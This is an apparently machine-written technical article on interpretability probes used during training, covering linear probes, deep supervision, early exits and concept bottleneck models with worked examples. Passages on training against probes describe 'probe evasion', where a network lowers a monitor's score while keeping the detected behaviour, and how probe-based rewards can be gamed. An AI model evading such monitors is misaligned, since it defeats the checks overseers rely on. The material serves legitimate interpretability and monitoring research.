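# Interpretability probes used during training: effects on representations and failure modes

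## What a probe is and how it can enter training

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept, such as toxicity or the colour of a bird's wing, from a neural network's internal activations. Most researchers fit a probe after the network has finished training and use it to measure the network without changing it. Others use the probe during training, as a penalty, a reward, a layer of the network or a way to evaluate the data. This changes the network being measured, and may affect how it stores the concept, how well it does its ordinary task, and whether the probe's readings are still reliable.

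### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The first list encodes the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the tokens (words and fragments of words) of a sentence, and the last encodes the output. The lists in between contain the activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for a given input. A large language model has thousands of activations per layer for every token.

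The representation is the way information about the input is laid out in those activations. The same information can be easier or harder to use depending on its layout. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with an image of a lion. The raw image file holds at least as much information as the picture on the screen, but a person can quickly spot the lion only in the picture. Similarly, a later layer cannot add information about the input that earlier layers lacked, but it can put the existing information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

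Training sets a network's weights by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training computes the gradient, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The main task is whatever the loss mainly measures, such as naming a bird species or predicting the next token. Gradients reach a weight by passing backward from the loss through every operation in between, and a programmer can block that path at any point with a single instruction. Much of what follows depends on whether gradients can pass through the probe.

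### The linear probe

The simplest probe, and the most common, uses one weighted sum:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and w is a list of probe weights of the same length. The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the constant b shifts the total. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the concept is present.

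For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, h = (2, −1), and a probe has w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The weighted sum is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5. Adding b gives z = 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the estimated probability that the concept is present is about 82%. For another input with h = (0, 1), z is −0.5 and the probability is about 38%.

The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and z rises as h moves along it. Moving h at right angles to w leaves z unchanged. For example, h = (3, −4) gives the same z of 1.5 and the same 82% as (2, −1), although the two points are far apart. When h contains thousands of activations, a network can change them in thousands of independent directions without affecting the probe's score.

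For more than two classes, Alain and Bengio replace the sigmoid with the softmax function, which gives one probability per class. Non-linear probes first pass h through their own small network. This lets them find more complicated patterns, but makes it harder to tell whether a pattern came from the activations or the probe.

### Fitting a probe after training

To fit a probe to a network that has finished training, researchers freeze the network's weights, run labelled inputs through it and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then adjust w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is −log p for an input that has the concept and −log(1 − p) for one that lacks it. In the worked example, the cross-entropy is 0.20 if the input has the concept and 1.70 if it doesn't. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global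 one.

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) built a probe for the concept "snake" using photographs from 17 snake classes and an equal number of random photographs without snakes. They fitted the probe on 4,374 images and kept 170 for testing. The test set has to be separate from the data used for fitting. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses 50 activations from each of 100 sentences and splits them by sentence, with 80 sentences for fitting and 20 for testing. Splitting by activation would have put parts of the same sentence in both sets. Language models compute activations at every token, so one must also choose where to probe. One option is to probe a single position, often the last token, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026).

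Training a probe also requires labels. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probing therefore finds only concepts that a person has already thought of and defined well enough to build a dataset. The labels can, however, come from the network's own behaviour instead of human annotators. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) adds a hint to a question, compares the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint, and uses the comparison to label whether the hint had an influence.

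Alain and Bengio wanted their probes to work like thermometers, taking a reading at every layer without affecting it. They blocked the gradients from the probes to the network, and in their diagrams they marked the blocked path with the symbol for a diode, which lets current through in only one direction. Because the gradients are blocked, a probe can run during training without changing the network.

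### Decodable information and used information

If a probe does well on fresh examples, the concept is decodable, meaning that the activations contain enough information to predict it in a form the probe can extract. But the network may not use that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces this gap to the procedure. The network learns its task first, then the probe learns the concept from stored activations, and fitting the probe doesn't take into account how the network uses those activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

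High accuracy can also mislead because the probe may have learned a feature that merely correlates with the concept, or memorised its training examples. Researchers check for memorisation with control tasks, in which they train the same probe on random labels. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, because the concept may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

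Finding out whether a network uses a concept takes an intervention. One method, amnesic probing, deletes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction and then measures the effect on the network's output:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

In the example, h · w and w · w both equal 2.5, so the method subtracts w once and leaves h′ = (0.5, −1.5). The method makes w · h′ zero for any input, so the probe always gives the same answer, 27%. If the network's performance on its own task drops, the network was relying on something in that direction. If performance holds up, the network may still use the concept, since it may keep a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues add that the deletion can miss some of the concept or damage neighbouring concepts. Another method, activation patching, copies the component along w from an input that has the concept into the processing of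 one that lacks it. If the output shifts towards the concept, that is evidence that the network uses what the probe found.

A probe used to flag dangerous requests only needs danger to be decodable from the network's activations, so it can work without evidence that the network uses that information. This evidence matters more when training penalizes the probe's score. If the probe's direction holds only information that doesn't affect the output, the network can reduce the penalty by removing that information without changing its output.

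### Five ways into training

Alain and Bengio wondered what would happen if a network were trained to make some of its layers useless to linear classifiers. They remarked that in that case "we are no longer dealing with non-invasive probes". Researchers have since used probes, and built-in detectors that serve the same purpose, in five main ways.

| Where the probe enters | The probe's weights during training | Do gradients pass through it into the network? |
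|---|---|---|
| Concept loss with a jointly trained detector | Change together with the network's | Yes |
| Layer through which every prediction must pass | Usually change with the network's | Yes, from the concept loss; from the main task too if all parts train together |
| Frozen probe in the loss | Fixed | Yes |
| Probe score as reward | Usually fixed | No |
| Probe as labeller or filter of data | Fixed | No |

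A concept loss is an extra term that penalises wrong concept predictions. The network minimises the main-task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the main task. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the concept loss with respect to the activations is (p − y) w, where p is the detector's predicted probability, w is its weight vector, and y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. When the detector is underconfident, training therefore moves the activations of positive examples along w and those of negative examples against it. Because w is trained at the same time, the network and detector can converge on any direction that keeps the combined loss low. The detector's accuracy then no longer shows what the network would have learned without the concept loss, because that loss trained the network to represent the concept. To remove the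 concept instead, designers can reverse the sign of the term for the network while still training the detector to predict correctly.

The second arrangement is used in concept bottleneck models, where the first part of the network predicts concept scores and the second part predicts the answer from those scores alone. This partly addresses the problem that a network may not use the information a probe can decode from it. Sharkey and colleagues think that the components to which designers assign concepts are more likely to have a causal role in the output under this arrangement.

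When the probe is frozen, w and b stay fixed and training changes only the network. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a penalty of max(0, 1 + z) per token for an undesired property. It adds a second term that limits how far the network's answers to ordinary instructions may drift from those of the original model. In the worked example z = 1.5, so the penalty is 2.5, and its gradient with respect to h is w. One step of size 1 against this gradient takes h from (2, −1) to (0.5, −1.5), where z is −1 and the penalty is zero. Amnesic probing reached the same point above, though the exact match is due to the choice of b. Real training changes h indirectly, through the network's weights, but the change to h that lowers the penalty fastest is still to remove the component along w and leave the rest. Whether this also removes the behaviour depends on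 what the network was using to produce it.

The same paper describes two schedules that fall between a frozen probe and a jointly trained detector. In one, the researchers fit the probe for some further steps after each network update; in the other, they discard it and fit a new one from scratch. During each network update, the probe's weights stay fixed and gradients pass through it.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the network produces an output, receives a numerical reward for it, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. No gradient has to pass through whatever produced the reward, so it could come from a human judge. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, correct the reward for an unwanted concept to r′ = r − λs, where r is the original reward and s is the probe's z, which they interpret as the log-odds of the concept. They start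 from the known result that, if training also penalises departure from the original model with strength β, the best attainable model multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Subtracting λs therefore divides that probability by the odds of the concept raised to the power λ/β. With λ = β, the output with z = 1.5 has its weight divided by about 4.5, while the one with z = −0.5 has its weight multiplied by about 1.6.

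Even when no gradient passes through the probe, the reward can still be manipulated, because reinforcement learning changes the weights below the probe's layer. If the probe reads activations from the network being trained, those activations can shift so that outputs receive a higher reward even if the text is no better. Attaching the probe to a frozen copy of the network prevents this, but the trained network can still produce wording that the probe scores too highly.

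When a probe only labels or filters data, its score never enters the loss. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses a probe, or the average of ten probes, to pick the better of two responses. The network then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Bhalla and colleagues describe filtering, where the designer can remove single tokens, passages or whole examples, or give them less weight. In both uses, the probe's mistakes affect the dataset. If a probe scores blunt language as toxic, the data will favour less blunt responses, and the network will learn to avoid bluntness.

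### AUC and the three checking probes

Studies usually report a probe's performance as an AUC (some write AUROC), the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three toxic texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The toxic text scores higher in five of the six toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, if training lowers z by the same amount for every text, an alarm set at p = 0.5 may stop going off even though the AUC hasn't changed.

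It matters a great deal which probe produced the figure. The training probe took part in training the network, and its score is the least informative afterwards, because the training worked on that very number. A held-out probe covers the same concept but had no part in training. A retrained probe is a new one, which researchers fit to the network's activations once training has ended. (The probe that *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refits from scratch between updates is a training probe in this sense.)

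The training probe, a held-out probe and a retrained probe can disagree. In an invented example, texts with the concept have activations at (2, 2), texts without it have activations at (0, 0), and training penalises the model when a probe that uses only the first number detects the concept. After training, the concept texts are at (0, 2). The training probe's AUC has fallen from 1 to 0.5, while a held-out probe that uses the second number still scores 1. If the concept texts had moved to (0, −2) instead, the held-out probe would rank every pair the wrong way round, for an AUC of 0, but a retrained probe would give the second number a negative weight and separate the texts perfectly. A poor result from a held-out probe can therefore mean that the concept has moved, and only the retrained probe tests whether it is still decodable. A held-out probe whose direction is very close to the training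 probe's will also tend to fail along with it.

A high AUC for the retrained probe is good if the goal is to keep monitoring the concept, but bad if the goal was to remove it. None of the three probes measures behaviour, and a probe's score can fall while the network keeps doing what the probe was meant to detect, which is known as probe evasion. Studies therefore need to check the output separately. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses another language model to grade the replies, and also fits a new probe to compare its AUC with that of a probe on the original model. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* recomputes its main score with an auxiliary metric to check that the gains are not an artefact of the linear probe used in training.

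## Classifiers attached to the middle layers of image networks

In 2014 two groups trained image networks with extra classifiers attached to middle layers to make the networks more accurate. The classifiers resembled probes and were trained together with the network, but they predicted the main label, such as which digit an image shows, instead of a separate concept. Accuracy improved slightly, but later experiments found that a classifier attached too early can make the final one worse.

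### Deeply supervised nets

Researchers added the extra classifiers to counter vanishing gradients. Every operation between the loss and a weight multiplies the gradient by some factor. If each of 20 layers halves it, the first layer receives about a millionth of the original gradient and its weights hardly change. With a second classifier five layers up, the gradient from that classifier's loss is halved only five times, so about a thirtieth of it reaches the first layer.

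Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attached a classifier to every layer between input and output and minimised a summed loss:

total loss = output loss + Σ αₘ max(0, cₘ − γ)

Here cₘ combines the prediction loss of the classifier at layer m with a penalty on the size of its weights, αₘ sets that classifier's importance, and γ is a threshold. Once cₘ falls below γ, the term is zero and the classifier stops influencing the network. The middle layers therefore only have to support classification well enough to bring cₘ below γ, and after that the output loss determines what they learn. The method also allows αₘ to shrink towards zero over training.

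On MNIST's 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the extra classifiers cut the error from 0.50% to 0.39%. Both networks had a training error of 0.03%, so the extra classifiers improved performance on new images without improving the fit to the training images. With a different loss function, the test error fell from 0.56% to 0.51%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, the error with the extra classifiers was 9.78%, against 10.41% for the earlier design from which Lee and colleagues took their architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 34.57% against 35.68%.

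Lee and colleagues considered whether training every layer to have useful features might make the last layer worse, and rejected this concern mainly because their results were good. They also argued that if layer m already classifies well, every later layer could copy its input unchanged, and the final classifier would do equally well. This gives a lower bound on the final classifier's performance on the training data, but it doesn't show that the classifier couldn't have done better without the extra losses. They conceded that weights with a low output loss may not produce middle layers that classify well.

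### GoogLeNet's side classifiers

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, used two extra classifiers in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that won that year's ImageNet classification contest. Each was a small network with a convolution and a 1,024-unit layer, and predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output. The researchers added the classifiers' losses to the main loss during training, with a weight of 0.3, and removed both classifiers afterwards. They expected the classifiers to strengthen gradients, make the middle layers more discriminative and provide some regularisation, reducing overfitting to the training images.

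The winning result doesn't show how much the side classifiers contributed. *Interflow* (2021), a later paper on combining features from several layers, reports that they raised ImageNet accuracy by about 0.5% and that one side classifier did almost as well as two.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), the follow-up to GoogLeNet, gives evidence against the original explanation that side classifiers work by getting gradients to the early layers. Networks with and without side classifiers learned at virtually the same pace until both were highly accurate, and the network with them became slightly more accurate only near the end of training. Removing the lower of the two side classifiers did no harm. If the original explanation were right, the benefit should have appeared early in training, and the lower classifier should have mattered more. The paper concludes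 that side classifiers act as a regulariser, citing as evidence that the main classifier did better when the side branch contained batch normalisation or dropout, two techniques that reduce overfitting.

Other remedies for vanishing gradients soon followed. In the retrospective talk *Beyond the Final Layer*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) list residual networks and several kinds of normalisation layer among them. They still credit deep supervision with regularising shallow networks and making deep ones easier to train. They also add a use that had since become important, early exit, in which a network with classifiers at several depths can stop at the first confident answer and skip the remaining computation.

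### What an early classifier costs the final one

Early exit needs middle classifiers that are accurate in their own right. *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured how much adding one harms the final classifier. They added one extra classifier to a standard residual network (ResNet) and trained the network on CIFAR-100 with equal weight on the two losses. They repeated this for six evenly spaced positions, two in each of the network's three resolution blocks, and compared the final classifier with that of the same network trained without an extra one.

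The extra classifier lowered the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%, and the loss was larger when the extra classifier was attached earlier in the network. If the original network got 75% of the images right, a relative drop of 7% would leave it at about 70%. The extra classifier's own accuracy rose with depth, with clear jumps just after the layers that shrink the image and so summarise larger areas of it.

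Huang and colleagues suspected that the extra classifier pushes early layers to produce immediately useful features and discard information that later layers could have used to build better ones. They compared ResNet with a second architecture, DenseNet. Each ResNet block adds its output to its input, which mixes old and new information in the same numbers. Each DenseNet layer receives the separate outputs of all earlier layers, so it can still use information that an intermediate layer dropped. The extra classifier reduced DenseNet's final accuracy much less than ResNet's, and its position made little difference. The two architectures also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

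These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who used shallower networks and switched off each extra loss when it fell below a threshold. GoogLeNet's side classifiers had their own layers, and their losses were given a weight of 0.3. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, kept the extra loss at full weight in a network that already trained well without it. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) also warns that attaching simple classifiers directly to hidden layers may reduce performance in very deep image networks.

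### How early layers lose information

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, measured the suspected loss of information in a more extreme setting. They cut a 32-layer ResNet into modules and gave each its own linear classifier for the main label. Gradients did not pass between modules, so the early layers learned only from their own classifier. The practical reason for studying this setup was that it saves memory. On CIFAR-10, the test error rose from 7.37% for the ordinary network to 10.30% with two modules and 24.59% with sixteen.

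They then froze the networks and fitted a new linear classifier (a retrained probe for the main label) at every layer. In the ordinary network, the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth, as Alain and Bengio had found in networks with a loss only on the last layer. After the first module or first few, the classes were far easier to separate in the divided network than in the ordinary one, but later modules added little, and the ordinary network eventually overtook it.

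A linear probe would therefore have rated the divided network's early layers as better. To find out what those layers had lost, Wang and colleagues estimated two quantities. The mutual information between the activations h and the label y is

I(h, y) = H(y) − H(y | h)

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations and H(y | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With ten equally common classes, H(y) is 3.32 bits. They trained a fresh convolutional network to predict the label from h and used its performance for the estimate. If its average cross-entropy were 0.5 bits, the activations would contain at least 2.82 bits about the label. For I(h, x), the information about the whole image x, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from h and used the reconstruction error.

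In the ordinary network, information about the label stayed constant through all layers, while information about the image declined gradually as the network discarded what was not needed to predict the label. In the divided network, both fell sharply within the first few modules. These measurements are lower bounds, since a better classifier or decoder might have recovered more information, but the final error rates show that the network's later modules couldn't recover it either.

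An invented example shows how linear separability can rise while information about the label falls. Suppose an image has three yes-or-no features. Features a and b are random, the label is "yes" exactly when they differ, and feature c matches the label 80% of the time. An early layer can pass on only two of these features. A linear classifier can reach 80% using c, but at most 75% using a and b, because no single weighted sum separates "different" from "same". Training the layer for its own linear classifier therefore favours c, and the whole network cannot exceed 80%. Training through the final loss favours a and b, which a later layer can compare to get every label right.

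### A loss that keeps more of the image

Wang and colleagues' remedy was to reward each module for keeping information about the image while discouraging it from keeping nuisances, their term for anything that affects the image but is independent of the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. For the nuisance r that the activations retain most of, the ideal loss is

α[−I(h, x) + β I(h, r)]

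Nobody can easily compute I(h, r), but it cannot exceed I(h, x) − I(h, y). Substituting this upper limit gives

−λ₁ I(h, x) − λ₂ I(h, y), with λ₁ = α(1 − β) and λ₂ = αβ

In practice, each module except the last minimises λ₁ times the error of a small decoder that reconstructs the image, plus λ₂ times the loss of a small network that predicts the label. The label loss was either ordinary cross-entropy or a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together relative to the others. The last module trains on the usual loss alone.

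The test errors below are for the 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gives 7.37%. Decoupled greedy learning (DGL) is an earlier method equivalent to setting λ₁ to zero.

| Training of each module | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| Small network as classifier (DGL) | 8.69% | 11.48% | 14.17% | 16.21% |
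| Decoder and cross-entropy | 8.13% | 8.64% | 11.40% | 14.23% |
| Decoder and contrastive loss | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

The corrective loss roughly halved the error with sixteen modules, but left it well above that of ordinary training. Most of the improvement, 8.4 of 11.8 points, came from replacing the linear classifier with a small network, before any reward for reconstructing the image was added. This fits the invented example, since a small network can compare a and b itself, and the layer below no longer has to discard them. Wang and colleagues also found that early modules did best with a small λ₂ and later modules with a larger one.

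Huang's networks are closer to the usual way of adding a concept loss, because the final loss still reached their early layers and could preserve some of the features useful for the final task. Wang's sixteen-module result is better read as showing what happens when the final loss can't preserve those features.

### Early exits in language models

A language model can also have several exits, each predicting the next token from a different layer. Ordinary training seems to make the middle layers less suited to making these predictions. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) compared each layer of the Pythia language model with its final layer at successive stages of pretraining. The middle layers increasingly diverged from the final output, so exiting early became less reliable. Tuning for alignment and reasoning after pretraining moved agreement with the final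 output to even later layers.

Middle layers may be more useful for other purposes because they are not finished predictions. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested activations from every layer of three models on tasks that use the activations as summaries of a text. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last layer, with average improvements of 2% to 16%. Training those middle layers to predict the next token could reduce that advantage, though the paper didn't test this.

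Designers usually add a loss at each early exit. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes a weighted sum of the losses at all decoder layers, and reports that earlier work on small models found no harm to the full model. But when the larger T5-large stopped after only a few layers, its summaries had almost no overlap with the reference texts. The researchers then barred exits from the first few layers. *GREEN-CODE* (2025) fine-tunes code-writing models so that all exits share the original output layer. It allows no exit before layer 4 and warns of some potential loss of performance.

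Looped language models, which run the same layers several times instead of stacking new ones, give a more favourable result. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) compares a loss that scores the output of every pass with one that scores only a weighted mixture of all passes. It measures performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode a byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. When the output stage received only the last pass, the mixture-trained model got worse by about 0.2 bits per byte, while the model with a loss on every pass was unaffected. At every model size, the model with a loss on every pass also beat a baseline trained with randomly sampled numbers of passes. This is good evidence that an exit needs its own training signal, but it concerns quality at the exits, whereas Huang and colleagues measured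 how much an exit worsens the final output.

### From main labels to concepts

Unlike these classifiers, a concept detector predicts something other than the network's final label. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* (2022) doesn't count training on several different labels as deep supervision, but the same mechanism applies when the labels differ. Whenever a detector's loss sends gradients into a layer, it favours activations that the detector can use immediately, and these may displace others that later layers need. The image experiments suggest that the risk is greatest when the detector is linear, is attached to an early layer and has a large weight in the loss. They also show that high probe accuracy at the supervised layer is not evidence that the layer has kept the information the main task needs.

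The effect may not be the same size for a concept detector. A classifier for the main label trains an early layer to do the whole task, while a detector for wing colour trains it to represent one property, which may need only a few of the layer's many directions. If the final loss also trains the layer, the rest of the activations can still serve the main task, and the effect could be much smaller than 7%. The effect of concept supervision on language models is a separate question, and the pretraining of Steerling-8B, a language model trained with concept labels, provides some evidence.

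On the other hand, if the final loss doesn't reach the layer, training it to predict a concept protects less of the information needed to name the bird than training it to predict the species. A layer that perfectly predicts the species has kept everything needed, but the shape of the beak may be lost even if the layer perfectly predicts wing colour. The copying argument in *Deeply-Supervised Nets* therefore fails for concepts, since copying a perfect wing-colour score to the last layer doesn't name the bird.

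Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment on a similar situation. They pasted a handwritten digit onto each photograph at one of 64 positions, so each image had three independent labels: the digit, its position and the background. They trained separate networks on each label and measured how much information each network retained about all three. The divided networks usually retained less about their own label than the ordinary ones did. However, each network was trained on only one label, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an early layer is trained on the position and the last layer on the digit.

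Designers can also choose which concepts to train at each depth. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) arranges concepts in a hierarchy and attaches each to a chosen layer. Intermediate concepts train earlier layers and the main task trains the last, so early layers aren't trained to solve the final task directly. These layers can still carry information outside the concepts, because the concept detectors sit on side branches and the main path doesn't run through their scores.

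## Concept bottleneck models for birds and knee X-rays

A concept bottleneck model computes the label from its concept scores alone, so no information can bypass them. A user can see which concepts led to a prediction, correct a wrong score and get a new prediction. These models matched ordinary networks on knee X-rays and came close on photographs of birds. But later experiments showed that the concept scores also carry information about the label beyond the named concepts, and that the models often compute these scores from the wrong part of the image.

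### Joint, sequential and independent training

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary image networks into bottleneck models by resizing one layer so that it had one unit per concept. Call the part of the network up to this layer g and the part after it f. For an image x, g(x) is the list of concept scores and f(g(x)) is the predicted label. Joint training adjusts both parts to minimise a single loss:

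L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

This is the label loss plus λ times the concept losses, where y is the true label and cⱼ is the true value of concept j. Gradients from the label loss pass through f into g, so the label loss can change what the concept scores represent.

Sequential training blocks those gradients by training g on the concept losses, freezing it, and then training f to predict the label from g's scores. Independent training also trains g on the concepts alone, but it trains f on the true concept values from the dataset, so f doesn't receive g's predicted scores until test time. Koh and colleagues point out that joint training approaches sequential training as λ goes to infinity, and ordinary network training as λ goes to zero.

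### Accuracy on X-rays and birds

The X-ray dataset contains 36,369 knee images from 4,172 patients who had osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The label is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity, which Koh and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 3. They used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and dropped eight others that hardly ever occurred in the training images. Each X-ray has its own concept labels.

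The bird dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker had marked which of 312 attributes were present. These labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked as having black wings, every crow photograph got the label "black wings", even if a branch hid the wings. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. Giving all photographs of a species the same concept labels affects almost every later result on these birds.

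The table gives errors on test images. For X-rays, these are root-mean-square errors, so a grade error of 1 would mean that predictions are typically off by a full grade. A model that always predicted the average would have a concept error of about 1. For birds, the errors are the percentages of wrong answers. Joint training used λ = 1 for X-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds.

| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
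|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |
| Ordinary network with an added concept loss | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not worsen predictions, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the ordinary network. The sequential model also matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. On birds, independent training raised the species error by 6.5 percentage points over the ordinary network, and joint training raised it by 2.4.

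Concept training also made the concepts easier to decode. Linear probes on the ordinary network after training made almost three times as many errors on bird concepts as the bottleneck models did. Most attributes are absent from most birds, which makes a low error rate easier to achieve. But the F1 score, which counts only correct identifications of attributes that are present, shows the same gap (0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck).

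The network in the last row of the table was trained with a concept loss on its last layer, but it could predict the species without going through the concepts. It had the lowest species error of all. So although an early classifier for the main label can damage the main task, concept supervision late in the network helped on birds. Accuracy fell in the bottleneck models because they had to predict the species from only 112 numbers.

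Joint training's effect on concept prediction is less clear. In the table, it slightly lowers concept error on birds and slightly raises it on X-rays. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) repeated the bird experiment with a different network, VGG-16. Joint training gave higher species accuracy than independent training (78.8% against 77.5%) but lower concept accuracy (96.1% against 96.9%).

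### Correcting concepts at test time

If a radiologist sees that the model scored an image flaw as a bone spur, she can correct the score, and f computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the dataset's labels.

On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model did slightly worse than the others, but it did best once all ten concepts had their true values. This fits its training, in which f learned from true values. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

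The X-ray gains may be somewhat overstated. Radiologists recorded most of the concepts only for patients who had reached at least grade 2 in one knee at some point, and everyone else has zeros in the dataset as Koh and colleagues used it. A non-zero "true value" therefore gives information about the patient's history of grades as well as the concept.

On birds, the simulated expert corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only if that part of the bird was visible. In the sequential and joint models, f takes as input z, the weighted sum before the sigmoid. Since z has no natural "true" value, Koh and colleagues set it to its 95th percentile in the training data for a concept that was present and its 5th for one that was absent. Corrections helped the independent model most and did not improve the joint one. When they retrained the joint model so that f took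 probabilities instead of z, corrections did help, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

These corrections also gave the model more information than a birdwatcher could see in the photograph. They used the majority vote for the species, not the crowdworker's labels for the photograph. No two species have the same 112 answers, so a full set of corrections would identify the species by itself. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they assume that experts make no mistakes and that birds of one species always share the same attributes.

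### How a score can carry more than its concept

The joint models' poor response to corrections is a symptom of leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the main task beyond the concepts they name. Leakage could arise, for example, if species A and B both had red wings and matched on every other listed concept, but differed in tail shape, which isn't listed.

If the model used the concepts as intended, it would have to guess between A and B, for an average label loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69. But the label loss also sends gradients through the "red wing" score into the earlier layers. Training can change those layers so that the shape of the tail shifts the score a little, giving 0.70 for species A and 0.80 for species B. Both scores mean "yes", so an accuracy test counts both as correct. The label layer can then compute

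z = 100 × (score − 0.75)

which is −5 for A and +5 for B. After the sigmoid, the probability of species B is 0.7% for the first bird and 99.3% for the second, and the label loss falls to about 0.007.

The concept loss does little to prevent this. Lowering species A's score from 0.80 to 0.70 raises its cross-entropy from 0.22 to 0.36, an average increase of 0.07 over the two species. With λ = 0.01, that adds 0.0007 to the total loss, while the label loss falls by 0.69. Even with λ = 1, the drop in label loss would be about ten times the rise in the concept term.

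Suppose an expert confirms that a bird of species A has a red wing and sets the score to 1. The label layer computes z = 25 and predicts species B with near certainty. The accurate correction makes the prediction wrong because f had learned to use the score as a sign of the tail's shape.

More confident detectors don't remove the problem, because f takes the values before the sigmoid as input in Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 are close, but their values before the sigmoid are 3.89 and 4.60. That gap is larger than the one between 0.85 and 1.39, the values for scores of 0.70 and 0.80.

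Sequential training prevents the label loss from creating such a gap, but one may already exist. A linear detector's score depends on how far the activations lie from the boundary between "yes" and "no". If species A happens to have duller red wings, its birds will lie closer to the boundary, and f can learn to use the difference. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the detectors' weights as defining a space with fewer dimensions than the data, and notes that projecting the data onto that space preserves some of its structure. In independent training, f trains only on true values, so it never learns what a score of 0.70 or 0.80 might indicate.

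### Scores for concepts that have nothing to do with the label

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested sequential training with concepts that should have been useless. The main task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were always false, and a model that used only the concepts could do no better than 50%. They trained the concept detectors without the odd-or-even labels, froze them, and trained a second network on the detectors' scores, which reached 69% accuracy on the main task.

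Although every score meant "no", some images looked more like a 4 than others. The "is a 4" scores had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone could be used to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

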